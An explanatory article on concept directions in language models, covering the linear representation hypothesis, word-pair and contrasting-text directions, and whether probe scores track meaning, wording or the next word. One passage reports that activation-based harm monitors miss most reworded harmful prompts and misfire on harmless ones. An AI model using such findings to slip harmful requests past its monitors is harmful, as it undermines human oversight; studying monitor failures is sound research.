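# Concept directions in language models: extracting them, ranking contexts by them, and testing whether they track meaning or wording

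## What a concept direction is and what its alignment with a text could reflect

A concept direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers compute from a language model's internal state and take to represent one concept or contrast, such as gender, size or fear. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. As it reads, it converts each word into a long list of numbers called an activation. Concept directions are based on the idea that some changes in what a text is about correspond to movement along a straight line in the space of these activations. On a size direction, texts about large things should lie toward one end, or pole, and texts about small things toward the other.

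Researchers use such directions for probing and steering. In probing, they compare a text's activation with the direction to estimate how strongly the concept is present. In steering, they add the direction to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the output toward one pole. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did both for about a thousand pairs of opposed concepts in models from three families. Probing does not establish which property of a text produces a high score.

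### How a text becomes a vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a fixed vector that enters the model and passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the transformer, the standard architecture, as a running sum in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The paper calls this running vector the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is an activation, which holds hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each token has one activation per layer, so a text of 100 tokens in a model with 36 layers yields 3,600 activations, and a researcher has to choose which of them to use.

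Part of each layer works on one token at a time. The other part, attention, copies information from the residual stream of earlier tokens into that of later ones. Because of attention, the activation at "bank" can reflect a river mentioned in the previous sentence as well as the word "bank" itself. This is why researchers speak of scoring a context, meaning all the text the model has read up to that point, even though the vector belongs to a single token.

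The score itself is usually a dot product or a cosine. To get the dot product of two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. Take a direction v = (3, 4) and an activation a = (4, 3). Their dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24. The cosine divides this by the lengths of both vectors, which removes the effect of length and leaves only the angle:

cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (‖a‖ ‖v‖) = 24 / (5 · 5) = 0.96

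An activation twice as long, (8, 6), has a dot product of 48 with v and the same cosine, 0.96. The activation (4, −3) is at a right angle to v, so its dot product and cosine are both 0. The activation (−3, −4) points in the opposite direction to v, so its cosine is −1. Real activations have thousands of entries instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.

The model relies on dot products too, at the very end. Each token in the vocabulary has a second fixed vector, its unembedding, and the model compares the activation from the last layer with all of them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the rule as

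P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

where λ(x) is the final activation for the context x and γ(y) is the unembedding of the candidate next token y. The better the two line up, the likelier the token.

The same running vector first represents the token just read and later the prediction of the next one. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which word tends to follow which, for instance "Obama" after "Barack". In a full model, the change happens somewhere between the first and last layers. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) reports results from a 12-layer transformer using linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a label from activations. The probes recovered the previous token fairly well at layer 10, with a loss of 2.16 (lower is better), and much worse at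 layer 12, with a loss of 3.98. Much of the difficulty in interpreting a score comes from the model using the same vector for both purposes.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Work on concept directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a network stores a concept as a direction and that how far an activation extends along that direction corresponds to how much of the concept is present.

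The idea grew out of word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that simple arithmetic on these vectors captured relations between words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The effect was inconsistent, however. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

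Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised the general claim about neural networks in 2022. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The objects of study have also changed. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues extracted directions for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, using activations that depend on the whole context.

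The hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions covers several claims, which have to be judged separately. They differ partly in scope. The strong version, that networks represent all their concepts as directions, is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that networks represent some concepts this way, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify one model, one location in it, one concept and one set of texts. Their best illustration is a network that had learned the board game Othello. For the same board, linear probes distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99% accuracy.

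Another distinction concerns what "linear" asserts. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. The labels vary from author to author, and "subspace" even has two senses:

| What the claim asserts | Example | Names for it |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between the poles is roughly constant | "queen" minus "king" resembles "woman" minus "man" | displacement (Yao and colleagues); subspace (Park and colleagues) |
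| A weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the concept | a linear probe detects French text | decoding (Yao and colleagues); measurement (Park and colleagues) |
| The activation is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by its amount | so much "cat" plus so much "happy" | superposition (Yao and colleagues) |
| Adding a vector changes this concept in the output and leaves others alone | steering from English to French | intervention (Park and colleagues) |
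| The concept may need a plane or something larger | days of the week | subspace (Yao and colleagues) |

The vector that a concept contributes to the activation can differ from the vector that reads the concept back out, even when there are only two concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this difference with "cat" and "happy". Suppose each unit of "cat" contributes (1, 0) and each unit of "happy" contributes (1, 1). A text with 2 units of "cat" and 3 of "happy" has the activation 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). Its dot product with the cat vector (1, 0) is 5, which is too high because the 3 units of "happy" add 3. Its dot product with (1, −1) is 5 − 3 = 2, the correct amount. A text with 3 units of "happy" and none of "cat" has the activation (3, 3) and would still score 3 on the cat vector.

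A reading vector can predict a concept well while partly representing something correlated with it. Park and colleagues point out that if the French texts in a collection were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) concludes that a direction can predict a concept through such correlations without being the one along which steering works best. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it to produce its output.

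### Meaning, wording and the next word

A direction can separate its poles perfectly because it tracks the meaning of the texts, their wording, or the word the model is about to predict. Meaning here is whatever stays the same when someone faithfully paraphrases or translates a text. Wording is the text as a string, including its words, register, format and language. The word the model is about to predict is part of neither because it is not yet in the text.

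Suppose a researcher has a size direction with "large" as its positive pole, reads the activation at the last token, and finds that three invented contexts all score high. The first is a complete sentence:

> The surveyors needed nine days to walk around the lake.

No size adjective appears in it, and none is due next. The likeliest source of the score is that the lake must be large, and a French translation should then score about as high. The next context stops partway through:

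> By and large, the committee agreed

Here the word "large" occurs and nothing is large. If the score comes from that word, it should drop when "By and large" becomes "On the whole", although the meaning has not changed. The last one is odder:

> The opposite of small is

This text doesn't describe the size of any object, and its only size word belongs to the opposite pole. But the next word is almost certainly "large" or "big", and the last-layer activation has to align with the unembeddings of those words for the model to predict them. For directions made from word pairs, this link is exact because the final-layer score determines the relative odds of the two words in a pair coming next.

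Trained models contain directions of the last two kinds. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained without labels to split activations into many rarely active directions, called features. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. One feature in layer 8 responds to the token "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as it might after the token "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" as output, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features in the first half of the layers tended to match the tokens that activated them, and features in the last third tended to match the tokens they promoted. Features in between did neither very much, which makes the middle layers a reasonable place to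 look for meaning, although a low score on both measures does not by itself show that a feature tracks meaning. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses nearly the same division in its instructions for automatic labelling, which separate input features, "say X" features and an abstract remainder.

Texts that differ in meaning but hardly at all in wording give better evidence that a direction tracks meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol, and varied only the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. At the digit itself, early layers showed no clear difference. In late layers, the score on the "terrified" direction was higher for the dangerous dose, with the largest difference at the colon just before the model's reply. Emotional vocabulary can hardly explain this difference, since only one digit changed, but the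 coming reply might. In a separate test on eight prompts, emotion scores at that colon correlated at 0.87 with scores across the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The higher "terrified" score may therefore reflect the danger in the message, the alarmed answer the model is about to write, or both.

Ordinary text makes the three explanations even harder to separate, because people who write about large things use words for largeness repeatedly. In "Blue whales are enormous, and even a newborn calf is already", the subject is large, the word "enormous" appears, and "huge" is a likely next word. Someone who reads a list of top-scoring passages like this one will name the direction "large size", whichever of these properties put the passages at the top. Reading the list cannot show which explanation is right, because all three fit every passage on it.

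Some concepts are easier than others to detect from wording alone. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a classifier that uses only counts of words and word pairs, not a model's activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On sentiment, a method that used activations beat the word counts by 13 percentage points. A high detection rate for toxicity is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures more than vocabulary.

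Whether a direction tracks meaning or wording matters most when it is used as a monitor, for example to flag harmful requests. A monitor that tracks wording will miss harmful requests phrased in unfamiliar words and raise false alarms on harmless texts that contain dangerous-sounding words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports such false alarms, with probes classifying talk about strategy inside a game as harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports misses. Its activation monitors were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but one of them, Latent Guard, caught only 23% of reworded harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

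## Making a direction from word pairs

The simplest way to make a concept direction uses pairs of words and needs no texts. A researcher lists pairs that differ in one concept and looks up each word's unembedding, the vector that the model uses to predict that word. The researcher then subtracts the first word's unembedding from the second's in each pair and averages the differences to get the direction. For gender, the pairs might be man/woman and king/queen, and for size, small/big and short/tall. With the words in this order, "female" and "large" are the positive ends of the two directions.

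An invented model whose vectors have only three entries shows the arithmetic:

| Pair | First word | Second word | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| man, woman | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| king, queen | (3, 0.2, 1) | (3, 1.8, 1.2) | (0, 1.6, 0.2) |
| Mean | | | (0, 1.8, 0.1) |

The first entry, which is larger for royalty, cancels in the subtraction. The third entry differs a little between "king" and "queen" for a reason unrelated to gender, and averaging halves that difference.

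Park and colleagues call such words counterfactual pairs, meaning two possible outputs that differ only in the value of one concept. They define a concept as anything about the output that can change in isolation. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English-to-French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because they cannot vary independently.

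By their definition, the unembeddings represent a concept linearly if the differences within all its pairs point the same way, whatever their lengths. In real pairs, the differences only roughly align. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a model with seven billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and unembeddings of 4,096 entries. The concepts included gender, with 11 pairs such as actor/actress, and size, with 20 pairs from ChatGPT-4. For each pair, they computed the direction from the concept's other pairs, then measured how far the left-out difference extended along it. The left-out differences aligned with the direction much better than differences between randomly chosen words, except for the relation of a thing to its part, as in bus/seats.

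### What the score measures

Write c(x) for the final activation on a context x, u(y) for the unembedding of a word y, and Z(x) for the sum of exp(c(x) · u(y)) over the whole vocabulary. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the model's next-word rule gives log P(queen | x) = c(x) · u(queen) − log Z(x), and the same for "king". Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z(x):

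log P(queen | x) − log P(king | x) = c(x) · (u(queen) − u(king))

Suppose the invented model has the activation c = (0.5, 0.6, −0.2). The right-hand side is 0.6·1.6 − 0.2·0.2 = 0.92, and exp(0.92) is about 2.5, so the model gives "queen" about 2.5 times the probability of "king". For "woman" over "man", the dot product is 1.2 and the ratio is about 3.3. The score on the mean direction is 0.6·1.8 − 0.2·0.1 = 1.06, which is halfway between 0.92 and 1.2 because the dot product with an average is the average of the dot products. A final-layer score on a word-pair direction is therefore the average log-odds that the second word of a pair comes next instead of the first, which measures the likely next word rather than the topic of the text.

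The two can come apart completely:

> The opposite of king is

Say a model gives "queen" a probability of 90%, "king" 1%, "woman" 0.2% and "man" 0.1%. The log-odds are 4.5 for queen/king and 0.7 for woman/man, so the score is their average, 2.6, which is strongly female even though the only gendered word in the text is male. Park and colleagues used a real context of the opposite kind, "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the". They kept only contexts after which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king", so this one must score as male on the king/queen difference, although its only gendered word is "queen".

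The score also doesn't measure how likely either word is. If the invented model's vocabulary held only its four words, "queen" would have a probability of 51% after the context above. If we add a fifth word, "the", with the unembedding (10, 5, −5), its dot product with c is 9. The probability of "the" is then 99.7% and that of "queen" falls to 0.13%, but the gender score is still 1.06.

The score could still reflect meaning. After a finished sentence about a lake that takes nine days to walk around, neither "big" nor "small" is likely to come next, but the odds between them could still favour "big" because the lake is big. The identity tells us what the score equals, but doesn't explain why the odds came out as they did. It is also exact only for the final vector, which the model multiplies with the unembeddings. Later processing can still change activations at earlier layers, so scores there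 need not match any odds.

### Reading a concept and changing it

The identity also connects two of Park and colleagues' three senses of a linear concept. If u(queen) − u(king) is a positive multiple of one direction shared by all the pairs (the subspace sense), then the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the same multiple of the score (the measurement sense). The multiple can vary from pair to pair.

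Park and colleagues conclude that a word-pair direction might be an ideal probe, because it is computed without the texts from which a trained probe can learn correlated concepts. But the word pairs can have correlations too, as the German example below shows.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines the third sense, intervention, by two conditions. Adding any positive amount of the vector must make the attribute more probable and leave the probabilities of all causally separable attributes unchanged. Park and colleagues define this vector using pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The difference between the two activations should shift only the odds of gender.

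The direction made from words is generally not this vector. If we multiply the second entry of every unembedding in the invented model by 10 and divide the second entry of every activation by 10, all the dot products between activations and unembeddings stay the same, so the rescaled model makes exactly the same predictions. The direction becomes (0, 18, 0.1), the activation becomes (0.5, 0.06, −0.2), and the score is still 1.06. But adding the direction to the activation raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2.9 in the original model and by 288 in the rescaled one. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert a reading vector into an adding vector consistently under all such changes of coordinates, unless we first assume a way of measuring lengths and angles.

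Park and colleagues proposed the causal inner product, which they estimate from how unembeddings vary across the vocabulary. They used it to convert the gender direction, then added the result to the activation for "Long live the". When they added the largest amount they tried, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

### The test on French and Spanish texts

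To check the measurement sense on real text, Park and colleagues built a French-to-Spanish direction from 35 translation pairs such as année/año. They took 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts of random length from Wikipedia and computed the dot product of each context's final activation with the direction. French contexts should score below zero and Spanish ones above, and the paper's two histograms separate this way, though it gives no accuracy figure. As a control, they scored the same contexts on the male-to-female direction. Those histograms overlapped, and the score did not help tell the languages apart.

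Each French context came from an article where the next word was a French word from a translation pair, such as "musique". Each Spanish context was likewise followed by a Spanish word, such as "música". The language of the context therefore always matched the language of the next word, so the test cannot show which of the two the direction responds to. A context like "The Spanish word for music is" would separate them, because it is in English but its next word should be Spanish. By the identity, it should score as Spanish if the model predicts "música".

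In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with eight languages (28 pairs) in three newer models: Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Qwen3-4B, French and Spanish contexts again separated along directions that involved either language, and overlapped substantially on male-to-female and German-to-English. They also separated to some extent on Italian-to-Portuguese, although the texts were in neither language. Marinov and colleagues attributed this to structure that related languages share. Whatever the cause, two sets of texts can score reliably differently on a direction even when neither contains the concept the direction was made for. The gender control was easier to pass, since there is little reason to expect random French and Spanish articles to differ in gender.

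As a second kind of evidence, both papers report that directions for separable concepts are nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Marinov and colleagues accept that near-right angles can arise in any space with so many dimensions, and look at the exceptions instead. One informative exception is that directions involving German overlap with the direction from lower-case to capitalised words. Park and colleagues had seen something similar in LLaMA-2. German capitalises all its nouns, so a pair like ami/Freund differs in the case of its first letter as well as in language.

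### Why next-word training produces such directions

Nobody tells a language model which words differ in gender. One explanation for why the differences line up anyway starts from a table of which words follow which contexts. Here is an invented one, with a 1 wherever the word follows the context somewhere in the training text:

| | "He became a" | "His father was a" | "She became a" | "The throne belongs to the" | "An ordinary" |
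|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| queen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| man | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| woman | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subtract each column's average, so that every 1 becomes 0.5 and every 0 becomes −0.5. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, then rewrites the table as a sum of components. Each component assigns one number to every word, one number to every context, and has an overall strength, its singular value. This table needs two:

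- Gender, with strength 1.73. "Queen" and "woman" get 0.5, "king" and "man" get −0.5. "She became a" gets 0.58, the two contexts with "he" and "his" get −0.58, and the other two get 0.
- Royalty, with strength 1.41. "King" and "queen" get 0.5, "man" and "woman" get −0.5. "The throne belongs to the" gets 0.71, "An ordinary" gets −0.71, and the rest get 0.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* that training on next-word prediction leads a model to this decomposition, though the model never builds the table. In their simplified model, a word's unembedding ends up as its number in each component multiplied by the square root of that component's strength, apart from the unembedding's overall length and a rotation of the whole space. For the table above, this gives king = (−0.66, 0.59), queen = (0.66, 0.59), man = (−0.66, −0.59) and woman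 = (0.66, −0.59). So "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" are both (1.32, 0), which is the shared direction that the word-pair method looks for.

The contexts get their vectors from the same components, without using the words inside them. "She became a" lies on the female side only because "queen" and "woman" follow it. Replacing each context with a serial number would give the same result. Real models do process the words in their contexts, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis found the same pattern when they applied the method to simple children's stories. Contexts ending in "was so" or "was very" went with descriptive adjectives, and contexts like "want to" went with infinitives. They write that contexts "acquire meaning partly from what they predict". *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) presents its work as part of the same line of research, in which shared next-word distributions bring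 different contexts together.

Stronger components should also appear earlier in training. Under a simplified measure of error, the time a component takes to emerge is inversely proportional to its strength. A two-layer transformer trained on sentences about organisms followed this order. It had learned to tell animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data, and it learned finer groups, such as things that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

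The theory assumes that vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words, but LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 entries for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Single components are also often uninterpretable. In tables of 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts, Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine the signs of five to seven components before recognisable groups emerged, and these were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs. The gender component above is clean because the example is small and tidy.

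Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, reach parallel differences by another route. They assume that every word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts, and that a context settles some of these and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty and leaves gender open. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of female over male are the same for all pairs. The identity then gives

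c(x) · (u(queen) − u(king)) = c(x) · (u(woman) − u(man))

for all those contexts, so the two differences can disagree only in directions along which none of these activations extends.

Jiang and colleagues also give an argument that avoids the strong assumption of equal odds in every context. Some contexts determine gender, and after these the model has to push the probability of the wrong word close to zero, which requires a very large dot product. For each pair, this amounts to learning a boundary between male and female contexts. In problems of this type, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model during training, is known to converge to the boundary with the widest margin. The contexts are the same for every pair, so the widest-margin direction is the same too. The proof covers only this part of the training problem, but in simulations with three to seven concepts,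 the average cosine between unembedding differences for the same concept was 0.97 or higher, even though the links between concepts were random.

To check this on LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues took 150 random passages from translated books for each of four language pairs and subtracted each passage's activation in one language from its activation in the other. The average French-to-Spanish difference was closer to the related word-pair directions than to unrelated ones, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. This test gives better evidence about texts than the Wikipedia test because translations share their content, but it still does not separate the language of a passage from the language of its next word.

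Both explanations treat concepts as having two values, which suits gender better than size. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) compares two-valued and continuous properties in word vectors. When a few weakly related two-valued properties govern which words occur together, analogies can be solved by adding and subtracting vectors. When a continuous property governs this, the word vectors lie along a curve, but a linear readout can still recover the property. If size behaves like a continuous property, "big" minus "small" and "huge" minus "tiny" need not be parallel, but their average could still rank things by size reasonably well.

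### Where word pairs fall short

Few pairs of words differ in only one way. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "king" and "queen" also start with different letters and are neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging over 11 gender pairs shrinks a difference peculiar to king/queen to an eleventh of its size, but it doesn't reduce a difference that most of the pairs share, like the German capitals. Word frequency may be another shared difference. Park and colleagues made a direction from common words to rarer synonyms, such as bad/terrible, and under the ordinary dot product it overlapped with many supposedly unrelated concepts. The causal inner product reduced these overlaps a good deal. For the size pairs, the example that the paper prints is brief/long. A direction built partly from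 such pairs also measures duration, so a high score might come from a long meeting as easily as from a large lake.

The method also requires each word to be a single token. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so "princess" has no unembedding of its own and Park and colleagues had to leave it out. They could not avoid the reverse problem, where a whole word is also a fragment of other words. The French word "bas" is also the first token of "basalt" and "basilica", so the model uses the same unembedding for all three.

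The identity also fails for a two-token word. The log-probability of "princess" is the log-probability of "prin" given the context plus that of "cess" given the context and "prin". The second term depends on an activation that does not exist until the model has processed "prin", so it cannot be computed from any score on the original context.

Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, estimate that for most models, less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary database are single-token words. They propose representing a word as a frame, the ordered sequence of its tokens' unembeddings. Order matters because Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit" and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad", so averaging the unembeddings would give both words the same vector. They compare two frames by taking Park and colleagues' inner product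 of the first tokens, of the second tokens and so on, then adding the results with a correction for length. They define a concept as the frame closest on average to all the words that share it, and a contrast such as male-to-female as the frame closest to the difference between two concepts.

The evidence for frames is limited. The theory requires that no token's vector in a word be a weighted sum of the others. Valois and colleagues found that this holds for over 99% of words, but a handful of vectors with thousands of entries each will nearly always pass that test. They also found that words align with their own concept's frame while random frames do not, but some of this alignment comes from fitting the frame to those same words. For their strongest result, they generated text with Llama 3.1 by picking, from its few most likely next tokens, the one that best matched a woman-minus-man frame.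 The text moved towards "woman", and moved further when there were more tokens to pick from. Without this guidance, the text leaned towards "man".

Frames still need words, and some concepts have no suitable ones. Nguyen and Leng give the example of truthfulness. No single token makes "The earth is flat" false, and no swap of one word for its opposite would make false statements in general true. They therefore compute the direction from a model's activations on contrasting prompts instead of from unembeddings.

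## Making a direction from contrasting texts

No word pair captures truthfulness, but it is easy to collect true and false statements. A researcher can run both sets through a model, average the activations within each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result is the difference in means:

v = (average of a(x) over texts of the positive pole) − (average of a(x) over texts of the negative pole)

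Here a(x) is the activation that represents text x at one chosen layer. Suppose two texts about large things have the activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two about small things have (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (1, 1), so the difference is v = (2, 1). Each text's score is the dot product of its activation with v. The texts about large things score 9 and 7, and the texts about small things score 4 and 2.

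The gap between the average scores, 8 − 3 = 5, equals the squared length of v. This holds for any two sets of texts, so the positive set will score higher on average even if the researcher sorted the texts at random. Testing whether the direction separates the poles therefore requires texts that were not used to calculate it.

The formula does not specify which texts to use, what to choose as the opposite, which tokens to average into a(x), or whether to subtract anything else.

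### Four recipes

The simplest recipe puts a single word into a fixed prompt. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) needed vectors for many concepts to add to the activations of Claude models and ask the models what they noticed. For each word, Lindsey recorded the activation on the prompt "Tell me about {word}." and subtracted the average activation on the same prompt with other words filled in. A vector made from "dust" could represent fine dry particles or the word "dust", and this recipe can't distinguish the two because it uses only one wording for each concept.

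A set of sentences can express the same concept in several wordings. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 20 sentences exemplifying each abstract concept, such as betrayal, and 20 representing a contrasting concept.

Stories can show an emotion without naming it. Sofroniew and colleagues made a direction for each of 171 emotions by averaging over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average over all the emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) rebuilt their data with 12 stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, or 205,200 stories. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 23 emotions and told the story writer not to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym.

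Sofroniew and colleagues also removed what varies among emotionally neutral texts. This step uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the main directions of variation among the neutral texts, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − (v · p₁) p₁ − (v · p₂) p₂ − …

If v = (3, 4) and the only neutral direction is (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (3, 4) − 3·(1, 0) = (0, 4). In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) removed enough components to account for half the variance among 40 neutral stories. This step can't remove a habit of phrasing that occurs only in sad stories, because the neutral texts don't contain it.

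Scherbakov and colleagues give every concept a named opposite and generate the stories in pairs. A person writes only a sentence or two describing the contrast. A language model then invents a setup and writes two stories from it, one for the concept and one for its opposite, so both have the same premise, characters, genre and language.

| Recipe | Texts per concept | Average to subtract | Tokens |
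|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a fixed prompt (Lindsey) | 1 prompt | Other words in the same prompt | The last one before the reply |
| One word in a fixed prompt (Hahami and colleagues) | 1 prompt | 50 baseline words | All prompt tokens |
| Sentence sets (Hahami and colleagues) | 20 sentences | 20 contrasting sentences | All prompt tokens |
| Stories against all emotions (*Reading Between The Lines*) | 125 stories | All 23 emotions | From position 50 onward |
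| Matched stories (Scherbakov and colleagues) | 1,000 stories | 1,000 stories for the opposite | All after the first 50 |

The choice of tokens affects how much the vector reflects the text the model is about to write. The first three tokens of "Tell me about dust" come before the word that changes between prompts, so their activations cancel in the subtraction if the words have the same number of tokens. The difference between the averages over all prompt tokens then comes from the word itself and the few tokens after it. Lindsey uses a later token, where the model is about to write a reply about dust, so that vector may largely reflect the coming reply.

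Averaging over several hundred story tokens dilutes the effect of any single next-word prediction, but it doesn't remove the effect of prediction altogether. If frightening stories keep leading up to frightening words, their predictions will differ on average from those in calm stories.

### The opposite is part of the concept

The direction for "calm" depends on which texts the researcher contrasts with calm ones. In an invented model, activations have two entries, the first for pleasantness and the second for agitation. Calm texts average (1, −2), anxious texts (−1, 2), sad texts (−3, −2), lonely texts (−4, −3) and ashamed texts (−4, −1).

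Calm minus anxious is (2, −4), which mostly measures a lack of agitation. The average of the four other emotions is (−3, −1), so calm minus that average is (4, −1), which mostly measures pleasantness. The two directions rank texts quite differently, including joyful texts, which were not in the collection:

| Text | Activation | Score on calm minus anxious | Score on calm minus the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
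| Calm | (1, −2) | 10 | 6 |
| Joyful | (3, 3) | −6 | 9 |
| Lonely | (−4, −3) | 4 | −13 |
| Anxious | (−1, 2) | −10 | −6 |

On the second direction, joyful texts score as calmer than calm ones. The direction also depends on the rest of the collection. If joyful texts and proud ones at (4, 1) replace the sad, lonely and ashamed texts, the average of the others becomes (2, 2). The calm vector is then (−1, −4), so more pleasant texts score slightly lower on calm.

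Scherbakov and colleagues make this argument against subtracting the mean over all emotions, because most emotions in such lists are negative. They add that stories written separately for each emotion can also differ in topic, register and plot. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion, as *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* does, should make differences in topic matter less, but the characters and events can still differ.

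The drawback of using a named opposite is that a high score can mean either that the concept is present or only that its opposite is absent. In the table, lonely texts score 4 on calm minus anxious because they contain no agitation, although they are not calm in any ordinary sense.

Contrasting texts about large things with texts about small things should give a direction that orders things by size. Contrasting texts about large things with texts that never mention size could instead give a direction for any mention of size, so a story about a tiny mouse might score high on it. The negative of such a direction also has no clear meaning. Lindsey notes that the same is true of vectors made by subtracting an average over many words, whose negatives have no obvious meaning. When Lindsey added negated vectors to a Claude model's activations, the words the model reported noticing had no discernible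 pattern.

### How many stories a direction needs

In an October 2026 study, Scherbakov and colleagues generated enough stories to show how a direction stabilizes as the number of texts grows. They defined 1,036 pairs of concepts relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, or correct and faulty code. For each pair, two language models each wrote ten matched story pairs for every combination of five languages and ten genres, including diaries, news reports and fables. This produced 1,000 stories per pole and 2,072,000 in total, for about $500. They extracted directions from six models with eight or nine billion parameters, three base models and three trained to follow instructions.

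They then made directions from smaller samples and measured two things: how well a direction classified new stories, and how closely two directions from independent samples agreed. The ranges cover the medians for three models:

| Stories per pole | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

A direction made from 8 stories per pole already classifies well, but a second sample of the same size gives a very different direction. Good classification therefore doesn't show that the direction is stable across samples.

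A short calculation explains the gap. Treat a direction made from n stories per pole as the true difference d plus a random error whose squared length averages s²/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two independent errors are usually almost at right angles to each other and to d. The cosine between two such directions is then about

‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + s²/n) = 1 / (1 + k/n), where k = s²/‖d‖²

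Cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 at n = 8 correspond to k from 12.5 down to 9. The formula then predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for n = 128, which is the range Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

By the same reasoning, a direction from 8 stories has a cosine of 0.62 to 0.69 with d itself. That is enough for classification because the error affects the average scores of both poles about equally, leaving most of the gap between them intact. The error also makes individual scores noisier. This matters more when someone reads the few highest-scoring texts, since two directions that classify equally well can put different texts at the top.

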